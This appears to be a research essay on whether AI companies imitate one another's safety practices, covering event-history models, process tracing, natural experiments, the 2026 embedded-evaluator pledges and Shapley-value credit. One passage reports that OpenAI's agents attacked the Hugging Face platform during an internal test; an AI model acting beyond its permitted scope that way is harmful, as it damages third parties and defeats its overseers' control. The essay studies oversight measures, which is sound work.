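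Studies of other drugs have found that doctors influenced one another even after accounting for marketing. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar et al. (2011) found that this influence depended on how much of the drug the earlier adopters used. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports an effect among doctors in Manhattan that persisted after controlling for time, individual salespeople and local conditions, and estimates that influence between doctors added about 11% to the effect of marketing.

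Companies deciding on a safety framework in 2023 faced more uncertainty than doctors prescribing tetracycline, so they had more reason to look at what others were doing. But governments and METR were also telling them about frameworks, much as Lederle was telling doctors about tetracycline. A model of adoption that includes exposure to Anthropic but omits those contacts would repeat the tetracycline studies' mistake of leaving out Lederle's marketing.

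### Choosing a measure of exposure

No standard measure shows how closely one AI company watches another. A researcher could build several from public information, but each might also reflect something other than influence.

| Measure of exposure | How influence might travel | What else it might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for the same researchers | Candidates compare the two companies' policies | Similar technology and similar worries |
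| Selling to the same customers | Buyers ask why only one supplier has a framework | Demands that customers make of every supplier |
| Belonging to the Frontier Model Forum | Staff discuss their plans | Companies that already care about safety are more likely to join |
| Sharing advisers or former employees | Someone passes on unpublished experience | The adviser may have had the idea first |
| Relying on the same investors and cloud providers | Each company fears that the other will replace it | Pressure from the investors and providers themselves |

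The researcher should measure these connections before the adoptions they are supposed to explain, since new hires and forum memberships can result from adoption. Choosing one main measure in advance would also be sensible, because even if there is no influence, five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

The choice of companies matters as much as the choice of measure. The Seoul signatories are a convenient list, but they had all promised to publish a framework, so they were probably more willing to do so than other developers. A better risk set would include every company that was training advanced models in September 2023, whether or not it later made that promise. It would also drop companies once they stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection, for instance, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, so its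 failure to publish a framework afterwards is weak evidence of whether companies imitate their rivals.

### What eleven adoptions can support

Eleven companies adopted after Anthropic. Following the nineteen potential adopters from October 2023 to December 2025 gives about 125 observations, one for each company in each quarter until it adopts. Most of these observations provide no information about the effect of exposure if *aₜ* can vary freely, because only four quarters had any adoptions. In a quarter without adoptions, the model fits a very low probability of adoption for every company, so that quarter provides no evidence about the differences between companies.

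Suppose half the companies in the risk set have high exposure (1) and half have low exposure (0). If *d* of the *n* companies at risk adopt in a quarter, the quarter's contribution to the information about *r* is roughly

¼ × *d*(*n* − *d*)/(*n* − 1).

Before the factor of ¼ is applied, the four useful quarters contribute 1.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 4.0, which sum to 7.9. The standard error of *r* is then about 1/√(7.9/4), or 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the true *r* would have to be about 2.8 times as large, or 2.0. High exposure would then have to multiply a company's odds of adopting by about seven, which would raise a 5% chance to about 28%. The study would probably miss a smaller effect, even one large enough to matter for the early adopter's credit.

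The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the researcher measures exposure perfectly and includes no other company characteristics. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per effect in the model, which would allow only one effect here. Statisticians disagree about the rule, and Berry and Berry broke it with seven variables and 27 adoptions. But with eleven adoptions, some effects cannot be estimated. For example, none of the three Chinese companies on the list adopted a framework, so the best-fitting coefficient for being a Chinese company is minus infinity.

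The real data can settle little, even in the busiest quarter, the first of 2025. An American headquarters is a crude measure of exposure to Anthropic, since American companies compete with it most directly for staff. Fifteen companies were at risk of adopting that quarter. Five of the seven American ones adopted, compared with two of the eight others. If location made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would still arise by chance about 13% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which works well for small samples.

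Small changes to the data make a large difference to this figure. If G42 had missed the deadline and Inflection had met it, the probability would have been 1%. If we remove Inflection from the risk set because it lost staff, the probability becomes 10%. A result that depends so heavily on one or two companies isn't a good basis for deciding whether an industry imitates its leader.

Even a clear result for American companies would have another explanation, because most of them had also signed the White House commitments. Among the fifteen companies, five of the seven that had signed adopted a framework, as did two of the eight that had not. Grouping the companies by whether they have American headquarters gives the same counts, because the two groupings differ only on xAI, which is American but had not signed, and Cohere, which is Canadian but had, and both adopted. The data from this quarter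 therefore can't separate the effect of exposure to Anthropic from that of pressure from the American government.

### Pooling several practices

A researcher can get more data by studying many practices at once. Political scientists did this before they had event-history models. In 1969, Jack Walker compared how readily states adopted 88 different policies (Boehmke and Skinner 2012). After Berry and Berry's paper, researchers concentrated on one policy at a time. Boehmke and Skinner later returned to the question of whether some states are generally more innovative than others.

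For AI companies, the list could include safety frameworks, separate safeguards reports, screening for biological weapons, outside tests of internal monitoring, and rewards for people who report flaws. The model for company *i* and practice *p* would be

logit(*hᵢₚₜ*) = *aₚₜ* + *cᵢ* + *r* Σⱼ *wᵢⱼyⱼₚ*(*t* − 1).

The new term, *cᵢ*, measures how readily the company adopts safety practices in general. With data on only one practice, the researcher can't separate this readiness from exposure unless some other measure captures it. With data on many practices, a company that adopts everything early, whatever its rivals are doing, will have a high *cᵢ*, so the researcher won't have to attribute its behaviour to imitation. But *cᵢ* captures only readiness that applies equally to every practice, so it would miss the difference if a company were eager to secure its model weights but reluctant to let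 outsiders test its models.

The model also assumes that exposure has the same effect on every practice. Kreitzer and Boehmke warn that such assumptions are often false in studies that pool policies. For example, competition might spread published frameworks but have little effect on confidential security measures, in which case an average would describe neither effect accurately. A multilevel model can let *r* vary by practice while using data from all the practices to stabilize each estimate, but it can't measure that variation precisely with only a few adoptions per practice.

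Pooling practices adds less information than the same number of independent adoptions would. Suppose a researcher collects ten practices, each with eleven adoptions after the first, for 110 in all. If a company's decisions about different practices have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula used earlier for Galton's problem, the 110 adoptions carry as much information as about 20 independent ones.

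| Data | Equivalent independent adoptions | Smallest effect a study would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One practice | 11 | Multiplies the odds by about 7 |
| Ten practices, correlation of 0.5 | 20 | Multiplies the odds by about 4.4 |
| Ten practices, no correlation | 110 | Multiplies the odds by about 1.9 |

A company's adoptions of different practices are almost certainly correlated to some degree. A company that publishes a framework often adopts thresholds, safeguards and reporting rules on the same day, which is closer to one decision than to three. The Seoul promise covered several practices, so it could have affected all of them at once. One practice can also lead to another. For example, a company that promises to act when its model crosses a threshold will need tests to find out when that happens.

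Researchers usually allow for such dependence by grouping the observations by company when calculating standard errors, but with only twenty companies this can still make the results look more certain than they are. A permutation test is safer. The researcher keeps each company's adoption history intact, shuffles the connections among the companies thousands of times, and checks how often the shuffled connections predict adoption as well as the real ones do. The test still can't distinguish influence from unmeasured similarity among connected companies.

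The researcher should also choose the practices without looking at which ones spread. A list of familiar safety practices will contain those that many companies adopted, which would make imitation look more common than it is. The sample should include practices that one company tried and others ignored. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced many specific procedures, and a list drawn from their early documents would probably include many that did not spread.

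Practices that Anthropic adopted late would be especially useful for testing whether it influenced others. If close ties to Anthropic predict early adoption only of practices that Anthropic had already adopted, influence is a plausible explanation. If those ties predict early adoption just as well for practices that Anthropic had not yet adopted, they probably reflect a shared readiness to adopt safety practices, which could also explain the apparent effect of Anthropic's framework.

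## What statements, internal records and natural experiments can show

With so few adoptions to compare, a researcher may learn more by looking closely at how one company made its decision. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher works out what drafts, emails and minutes should contain under each explanation, then checks them.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

An explanation has to pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, OpenAI's managers can only have imitated Anthropic's policy if they had heard of it when they approved their own, but they could have heard of it and ignored it. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one does little to weaken it. Minutes showing that the managers approved a framework because Anthropic had one would be strong evidence of imitation. The lack of such minutes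 would be only weak evidence against it, because managers often follow competitors without writing it down.

The table shows the difference with made-up numbers. It starts from even odds that company B imitated company A.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if B imitated A | Chance if B did not | Probability of imitation if it is found | Probability if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: B's managers knew of A's policy before deciding | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
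| Smoking gun: B's minutes give A's policy as a reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Each of the three explanations has its own tests.

| Explanation | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | B's managers knew of A's policy before they approved their own | B's minutes give A's policy as a reason for approval |
| Common pressure | The request or problem reached B before B decided | B's managers approved a policy to meet the request before A published |
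| Shared source | The adviser's idea reached B before B settled on a design | A draft by the adviser, older than A's policy, has passages that appear in both companies' policies |

All three explanations appear to pass their hoop tests for the first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since both companies knew of the British request, METR's proposal and (almost certainly, in OpenAI's case) Anthropic's policy. The tests therefore eliminate none of the explanations, and only smoking-gun evidence would help much in choosing among them.

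An internal record would not necessarily settle the matter. For example, minutes that mention Anthropic would not show that the British request was unimportant. A plan that OpenAI's managers had approved before Anthropic published would be more decisive, because it would support common pressure and count against imitation.

### Which records deserve the most trust

The best evidence is a dated document that somebody wrote to get work done, such as a draft with its editing history, a budget request, or the minutes of the meeting that approved the policy. The people who wrote it probably weren't thinking about who would later get credit. Court exhibits are often documents of this kind, and the other side can challenge their authenticity. But lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, so an email may become public without the reply that changed its meaning.

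Later interviews are weaker evidence because people forget and already know the outcome. A company's own claims about its influence are weaker still unless they include something an outsider can check.

Even a good internal record needs careful reading. A researcher who has wanted a safety framework for years might email her manager that Anthropic already has one because she expects the argument to work. Her email would be poor evidence of her own reasons, but if the argument persuaded the manager, Anthropic's example still affected the decision.

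A recollection can be too imprecise to rule out imitation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, dated February 2026, Karnofsky writes that he had been pushing for Anthropic's 2026 revision "for about a year". OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025. If Karnofsky started in February 2025, OpenAI's revision cannot have given him the idea, but if he started in May, it could have. "About a year" fits both dates, and a dated memo would show which is right.

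Some company claims can be checked against internal records. Late in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how he tries to influence competitors through hiring. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but if it is true, competitors' recruiters should have notes from candidates who turned them down, dated before the company adopted the practice. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. The competitor would still be responding to Anthropic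 in that case, though because of a false impression.

Lawsuits may make more records public. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has released some emails from the company's first years, long before it had a safety framework. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general accuses the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, so the state would have reason to ask how OpenAI wrote its safety policies. The records of the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft would be worth requesting, and Microsoft may have its own copies. For Google DeepMind, the most useful record would be a draft from before September 2023 that linked thresholds to safeguards.

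### The embedded-evaluator pledges

The clearest public example of one AI company matching another dates from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this a unilateral commitment and asked governments to require it of other leading developers.

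Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, 12 September. He agreed that AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI was matching Anthropic, because Altman had the authority to commit the company, was openly answering Amodei, and promised the same distinctive kind of access within hours. It is hard to believe he would have made this promise that day if Amodei had published nothing.

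Even without Amodei's essay, OpenAI might have let in more evaluators that autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI then invited in three outside investigators, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had only two days on site at first, but that OpenAI asked them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI had therefore begun opening up to outsiders before the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman also said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He did not say whether those discussions had included embedded evaluators. An OpenAI plan for embedded evaluators dated August would show that Amodei's essay mainly affected the date and wording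 of the announcement.

The Hugging Face attack was also one of the two reasons Amodei gave for his proposal. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. The attack could therefore have affected OpenAI's pledge in two ways:

attack → OpenAI's pledge, and

attack → Anthropic's pledge → OpenAI's pledge.

The first route is a response to the problem itself, and the second is imitation. The other companies' reactions do not show which route they took. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and did not promise any evaluators. This fits imitation, because OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, but it also fits a response to the attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out.

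Shared advisers may have contributed too. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had argued for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. Anthropic therefore did not invent outside assessment, but Altman matched its specific offer of an employee's level of access.

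### What the companies had delivered by December

Anthropic moved first here as well, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public.

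METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it might help competitors, so readers could not properly check those conclusions.

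OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), and their terms varied.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Two planned assessments, one of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and one of its monitoring | Narrower in scope than METR had proposed |
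| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the details of the first and third pilots, and Mother Jones describes the limits on whom and what the evaluators can reach.

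This is useful outside scrutiny, but an employee would normally have far more access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded, rightly it seems, that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. By December, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, subject to heavy redaction, while OpenAI had kept only part of its own.

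OpenAI also gave a different reason for the programme. Its announcement connected the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September in which several companies promised outside assessment. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro reads the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI wrote only that the work "also" supported its commitments under the accord. The accord came seventeen days after Altman's pledge, so it cannot explain the pledge, though it may help explain why OpenAI carried out a programme at all. California's lawsuit is a less likely cause, because ITPro places it in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, and Transluce's post about its agreement is dated the Friday before, 13 November.

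Some of the similarity between the two programmes probably did not come from imitation. Before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both have trade secrets to protect, so each had its own reason to want that control. Both programmes also let evaluators tell readers how redactions limit their conclusions, a provision that may have come from the evaluators rather than from either company. METR had asked developers for openness about redactions the day before Anthropic's announcement, and Apollo Research treated the right to explain its limits as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

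OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within a day, but its programme came after a two-month delay and was considerably weaker. A researcher who recorded only the pledges would miss these differences. Amodei's example clearly affected OpenAI's promise, but there is much less evidence that it affected how much access the evaluators received.

### Risk Reports and Safety Roadmaps

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides another test because it introduced two new kinds of document in February 2026. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead with them. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals for the coming months and years, which are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund wrote soon afterwards that no other leading company explained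 its decisions in this structured way, which gives a baseline for later comparisons.

Other companies have since published reports similar to Anthropic's Risk Reports. By the end of 2026, Mowshowitz had praised risk reports from OpenAI and, "on some occasions", Google, but he doesn't say whether they followed Anthropic's format. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's reports broadly matches what California's law and the European code already expect companies to provide. A competitor's report would be evidence of imitation only if it went further than the law, for instance by regularly explaining to the public why the company had accepted a risk. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports and worked with other companies on trial assessments, so it could also have spread the format.

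Roadmaps would be a cleaner test because Williams and Freund identify no legal equivalent. If a competitor published dated safety goals and regular progress updates, the law would be a poor explanation. There is less evidence about whether any competitor has done so. An internal plan with similar goals would not count as adoption, since Anthropic's innovation was to let outsiders see when it fell short.

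Karnofsky expects imitation to affect quality as well as adoption. He argues that if several companies publish these documents, outsiders will compare them and press companies with poor reports to improve. To test this, a researcher could have reviewers grade successive reports without knowing their dates or which company wrote them. If OpenAI's reports improved on a topic soon after Anthropic covered it well, but not on topics Anthropic had neglected, imitation would be a plausible explanation. Better evaluation methods or a METR review could produce the same improvement, so the researcher would have to account for these.

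### After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable, but version 3.0 removed that language. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges by June, as Williams and Freund had feared.

If OpenAI's change means its rule about competitors' safeguards, it can't be a response to version 3.0, because OpenAI introduced that rule in April 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta are better candidates for having responded to version 3.0, since both revised their frameworks in April 2026. Neither loosened its framework overall, but Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

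Common pressure could easily explain the parallel retreat. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and this was true for every company before Anthropic changed its policy. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, every company had made a promise it did not expect to keep, and would have had a reason to drop it as more capable models brought it closer to a test.

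Anthropic's example could still have affected the timing by making a retreat look less unusual. Meta's drafts would help show whether it did. If Meta replaced "Do not release" before 24 February, when Anthropic released version 3.0, that release did not prompt the change. If the new wording first appeared in March, next to a lawyer's comment about Anthropic, the release probably prompted it.

### Natural experiments

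Researchers can use internal records only if someone releases them. A natural experiment requires an event that exposes some companies to a practice but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their willingness to adopt it.

Legal size thresholds could provide a natural experiment. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with annual revenues of $500 million or less from its main duties. If companies just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, a difference in their behaviour shows the effect of the law. The law makes larger companies publish safety frameworks for reasons unrelated to their smaller rivals, so a researcher could measure imitation by checking whether the smaller companies then do the same.

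Suppose the law raises the share of large companies with a certain provision by 60 percentage points. Small companies that compete closely with them become 12 points more likely to adopt it than small companies that don't. The estimated effect of imitation is

12 / 60 = 0.2.

A small company would then be 20 percentage points more likely to adopt the provision if all its large rivals had adopted it than if none had.

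This assumes that the law affects the small companies only through their rivals' behaviour. The assumption fails if close competitors are also the ones growing fastest and preparing to cross the threshold, or if customers start asking every supplier for the same document. There may also be too few companies near the $500 million threshold. The law can't have had much effect on whether the largest developers published a framework, since most already had one. The method would work better for a practice that few companies followed before the law required it, such as publicly justifying every material change.

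When a law covers some companies before others, a researcher could also measure how much adoption rose among the covered companies after the law took effect and subtract the rise among companies it did not yet cover. If adoption rose from 30% to 70% in the first group and from 20% to 35% in the second, the estimated effect of the law would be 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. This assumes that without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If companies in the second group imitated those in the first, part of their 15-point rise would also be an effect of the law, and the estimate would be too low.

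The largest developers sell their models almost everywhere, so they can't serve as a comparison group for one another. Many also prepare before a law takes effect, as Anthropic did with its compliance framework. Particular rules may be more useful. For example, New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. If a developer that isn't subject to New York's law adopts the 72-hour limit soon after its competitors do, its own legal duties can't be the reason, though it might have taken the number from an adviser or expect a similar law at home.

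### A randomised offer of drafting help

The most reliable approach would be to create the differences in exposure deliberately. METR or another adviser could offer to help smaller developers write a safety framework, and randomly choose which to help first. Advisers have limited staff, so some developers would have to wait anyway. Comparing the two groups would show how much an adviser's help affects adoption.

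To study imitation, the researcher would randomise groups of competitors. The adviser would help one developer publish a framework in half the groups and nobody in the other half. In every group, the researcher would then track whether a competitor that had not been offered help published a framework. If 10% of these competitors would normally publish within a year and a rival's example raised that to 30%, the study would need about 60 groups in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means at least 240 developers. It would be difficult to find that many among companies that train their own models, but it may be possible among those that adapt other companies' models.

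The adviser's help must affect competitors only through the framework that the first developer publishes. This condition would fail if the developer passed the adviser's draft to a friend at another company, or if the adviser posted the template online during the study. Even if many developers turn down the offer, as they might, the researcher should compare all those that received it with those that did not, because developers that accept are probably more interested in safety to begin with.

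A smaller experiment could test how an early adopter's text affects what others write. The adviser would help every developer, but give a randomly chosen half Anthropic's policy as an example and the rest a generic template. If the developers given Anthropic's policy wrote frameworks with more of its thresholds and wording, the difference would be an effect of Anthropic's text. If many of the developers given the template looked up Anthropic's policy themselves, the study would underestimate its influence. Even a clear result might not apply to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have large policy teams and attract far more attention from governments than small developers do.

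## How much credit an early adopter deserves

A researcher who knew exactly how Anthropic's policy had affected each competitor would still have to work out what that effect was worth. The policy could prevent serious harm by leading a company to adopt a good safeguard a year sooner, but it achieves nothing if a company clearly copies it and the staff ignore the copy.

### Counting company-months

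One way to measure an early adopter's effect on others is to add up what it changed at each later company. For company *j*, let *Tⱼ* be the number of months by which the early adopter brought adoption forward, and let *vⱼ* be the value of having the practice there for one month. Let *Qⱼ* be the value of any other change, such as a stricter version of the practice, or adoption by a company that would otherwise never have adopted. The total effect is

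Σⱼ (*vⱼTⱼ* + *Qⱼ*).

Both terms can be negative. If company B waits to see how the practice works at company A, A's example delays B's adoption. If B copies a weak threshold from A when it would otherwise have written a stricter one, *Q* is negative.

Suppose five companies follow the early adopter, a month of the practice is worth the same at each, and nothing else changes. We can then count the effect in company-months. The figures below are made up.

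| Explanation | Probability | Months sooner at each company | Company-months | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.3 | 24 | 120 | 36 |
| Common pressure | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Shared adviser | 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Expected effect | | | | 42.5 |

Copying accounts for 85% of the expected effect, even though it is a less likely explanation than common pressure. Someone who considered only the most likely explanation would credit the early adopter with just 5 company-months.

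The expected effect depends heavily on the probabilities. Each ten percentage points moved from common pressure to copying adds 11.5 company-months. The expected effect is 19.5 company-months with a 10% chance of copying and a 70% chance of common pressure, and 65.5 with a 50% chance of copying and a 30% chance of common pressure. The assumption that copying brought adoption forward by 24 months matters about as much. If the figure were 12 months, the original estimate of 42.5 would fall to 24.5. Two people could therefore agree on everything in the published record and still reach estimates of the credit that differ by a factor of about three.

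The value of the practice matters even more, because it multiplies everything else. If a framework doesn't change how a company tests or protects its models, *v* is zero and so is the credit, however many companies copied it. A safeguard worth ten units a month that reached one competitor six months sooner would earn 60, more than the total in the example above. The value could even be negative, for instance if a weak policy reassured legislators who would otherwise have passed a stronger law.

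### Estimates from animal welfare and lead paint

Charities that campaign for changes in corporate or government policy face the same problem and have tried to quantify it. In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, Šimčikas estimated the effect of persuading food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. American companies that had pledged to stop used 210 to 270 million hens a year. Some of those hens would have been cage-free anyway, which left 160 to 210 million that the campaigns could have helped.

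He then allowed for broken promises, predicting that 48% to 84% of the hens covered by cage-free pledges worldwide would benefit if campaigners did nothing costly to enforce them. For pledges about chickens raised for meat, his range was 1% to 94%. If AI companies kept their promises at the cage-free rates, the 42.5 company-months above would shrink to between 20 and 36.

One of Šimčikas's largest uncertainties was how many years sooner the pledges brought change. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at a large foundation, had earlier assumed five years, which he considered very conservative. Šimčikas used a range of 4 to 36 years. So even with hundreds of pledges to study, informed people could not estimate the effect to within a factor of nine.

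LEEP, a charity that works to eliminate lead paint, compares its programmes in 13 countries with a scenario in which it does not act. It acknowledges that this comparison leaves out what its staff and money could have achieved elsewhere. An early adopter's account should also include what its resources could have achieved elsewhere. For example, the engineers who built Anthropic's biological safeguards could have worked on its general security instead.

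Šimčikas estimated the combined effect of all the campaigning charities, partly because several of them could have influenced a single pledge. A combined estimate doesn't divide the credit among them, which a funder choosing between two charities, or between METR and Anthropic, has to do.

### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose Anthropic's example and a regulator's order would each have been enough to make five companies adopt a practice at once, and that the practice is useful for 24 months. The companies gain 120 company-months of useful practice. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either cause alone would have produced all 120. Removing just one would therefore change nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero.

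The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total differently. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. If *V*(*S*) is what a group *S* would achieve, and *P* is the group that arrives before contributor *i*, then *i*'s share is the average over all orders of

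*V*(*P* together with *i*) − *V*(*P*).

Anthropic and the regulator can arrive in only two orders. Whichever arrives first adds 120 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 60, half the total.

Two causes are seldom so evenly matched. If the regulator would have acted six months after Anthropic, it could have produced only 18 months of adoption at each of the five companies, or 90 company-months. Removing Anthropic would then reduce adoption by 30 company-months. Anthropic adds 120 if it is counted before the regulator and 30 if it is counted after, for an average of 75.

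| When the regulator would have acted | Anthropic's counterfactual effect | Regulator's counterfactual effect | Anthropic's Shapley value | Regulator's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Six months later | 30 | 0 | 75 | 45 |

The counterfactual effect, which the company-months formula measures, is what the world would have lost without Anthropic. The Shapley value instead divides the 120 so that the shares always add up to the total. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Neither made a counterfactual difference if the other would have invented it anyway, but it seems odd to say that nobody deserves credit for calculus.

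The counterfactual method can also assign too much credit. If frameworks would not have spread without both METR's idea and Anthropic's willingness to try it, each could claim the full 42.5 company-months, for a total of 85. *Shapley values*, an introductory EA Forum entry, warns about this double counting. A funder who rewarded both claims in full would pay twice for the same result.

### Dividing credit with an adviser

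Suppose METR's idea was essential, and Anthropic and one other company were each willing to go first. Adoption then needs METR and at least one of the companies. If the three join one at a time, METR's joining makes adoption possible unless it joins first, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Its Shapley value is therefore two-thirds of the total, and each company's is one-sixth. With *k* willing companies, METR's share is *k*/(*k* + 1), so it deserves more credit when more companies are willing to go first.

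Other measures give different answers. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed measuring a contributor's responsibility by how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have been enough to break it, each person gets one half. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies a version of this measure to three players with the same structure as METR and the two companies. This version gives each player one half and, unlike the Shapley value, doesn't take into account that one of them is needed in every successful group.

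But the Shapley value is awkward too, because it gives one-sixth of the credit to the other company for being willing to publish a framework, even if it never did. In one of Sempere's examples, three equally qualified people apply for a job, and all three get some credit for the work, although only one does it.

The shares also depend on how the researcher counts the contributors. When Anthropic and the regulator would have acted at the same time, each got half. If there were two regulators, either of which could have produced adoption alone, Anthropic's share would fall to a third. If the one regulator had two departments that both had to agree, counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to two-thirds. In Sempere's example about vaccination in India, counting the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one cut a charity's share from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000.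 The facts were the same under both counts, so a precise-looking Shapley value for Anthropic would partly reflect how the researcher divided up governments.

### Whether Shapley values should guide decisions

Sempere argues that people should try to maximise their Shapley values. He imagines twenty people who can either join a project worth 100, which fails if any of them is missing, or work separately on projects worth 10 each. If they all join the shared project, each can claim a counterfactual effect of 100, although together they produce only 100. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the shared project and 10 in a separate one, so people who maximise Shapley values work separately and produce 200 in total.

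The example is less damaging to counterfactual reasoning than it looks. A person who expects the other nineteen to work separately will see that joining the shared project would achieve nothing. The poor result occurs only if all twenty expect the others to join the shared project, and they could avoid it by talking to each other.

Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, makes a stronger case using three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so their separate contributions add up to 37.5%, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. If each team judged its work by the 12.5%, all three might give up on a project that was well worth doing.

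One commenter on the article replied that 12.5% is right only if the other two teams will definitely go ahead. If they might give up too, each team's work is worth more. The commenter also showed that using Shapley values can lead too many teams to try. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected gain after costs is 2 with one or two teams, but only 1 with three. When three teams are deciding, each has a Shapley value of one-third, which is above zero, so all three might go ahead. Another commenter answered that a positive value means only that acting is better than doing nothing, and that each team should compare it with its other options.

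As Carter explains in *Dilemmas*, the "share-of-the-total" view of credit holds that if two friends save 100 lives together, each should get credit for 50. The philosopher Derek Parfit criticised this view in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), arguing that people should instead compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they did something else. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates the argument with two people who save two lives together, neither of whom could have saved anyone alone. Each would have acted whatever the other did, so each should count two lives rather than one.

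A team that chooses projects by Shapley value can pick the worse one. Suppose a small safety team can either help spread a framework that a regulator is certain to require anyway or build a test that nobody else would build. The framework is worth 120 and the test 40. The team's Shapley value is 60 for the framework, because it splits the credit with the regulator, and 40 for the test. It would therefore choose the framework, and the world would get 120. If it built the test instead, the world would get both, worth 160.

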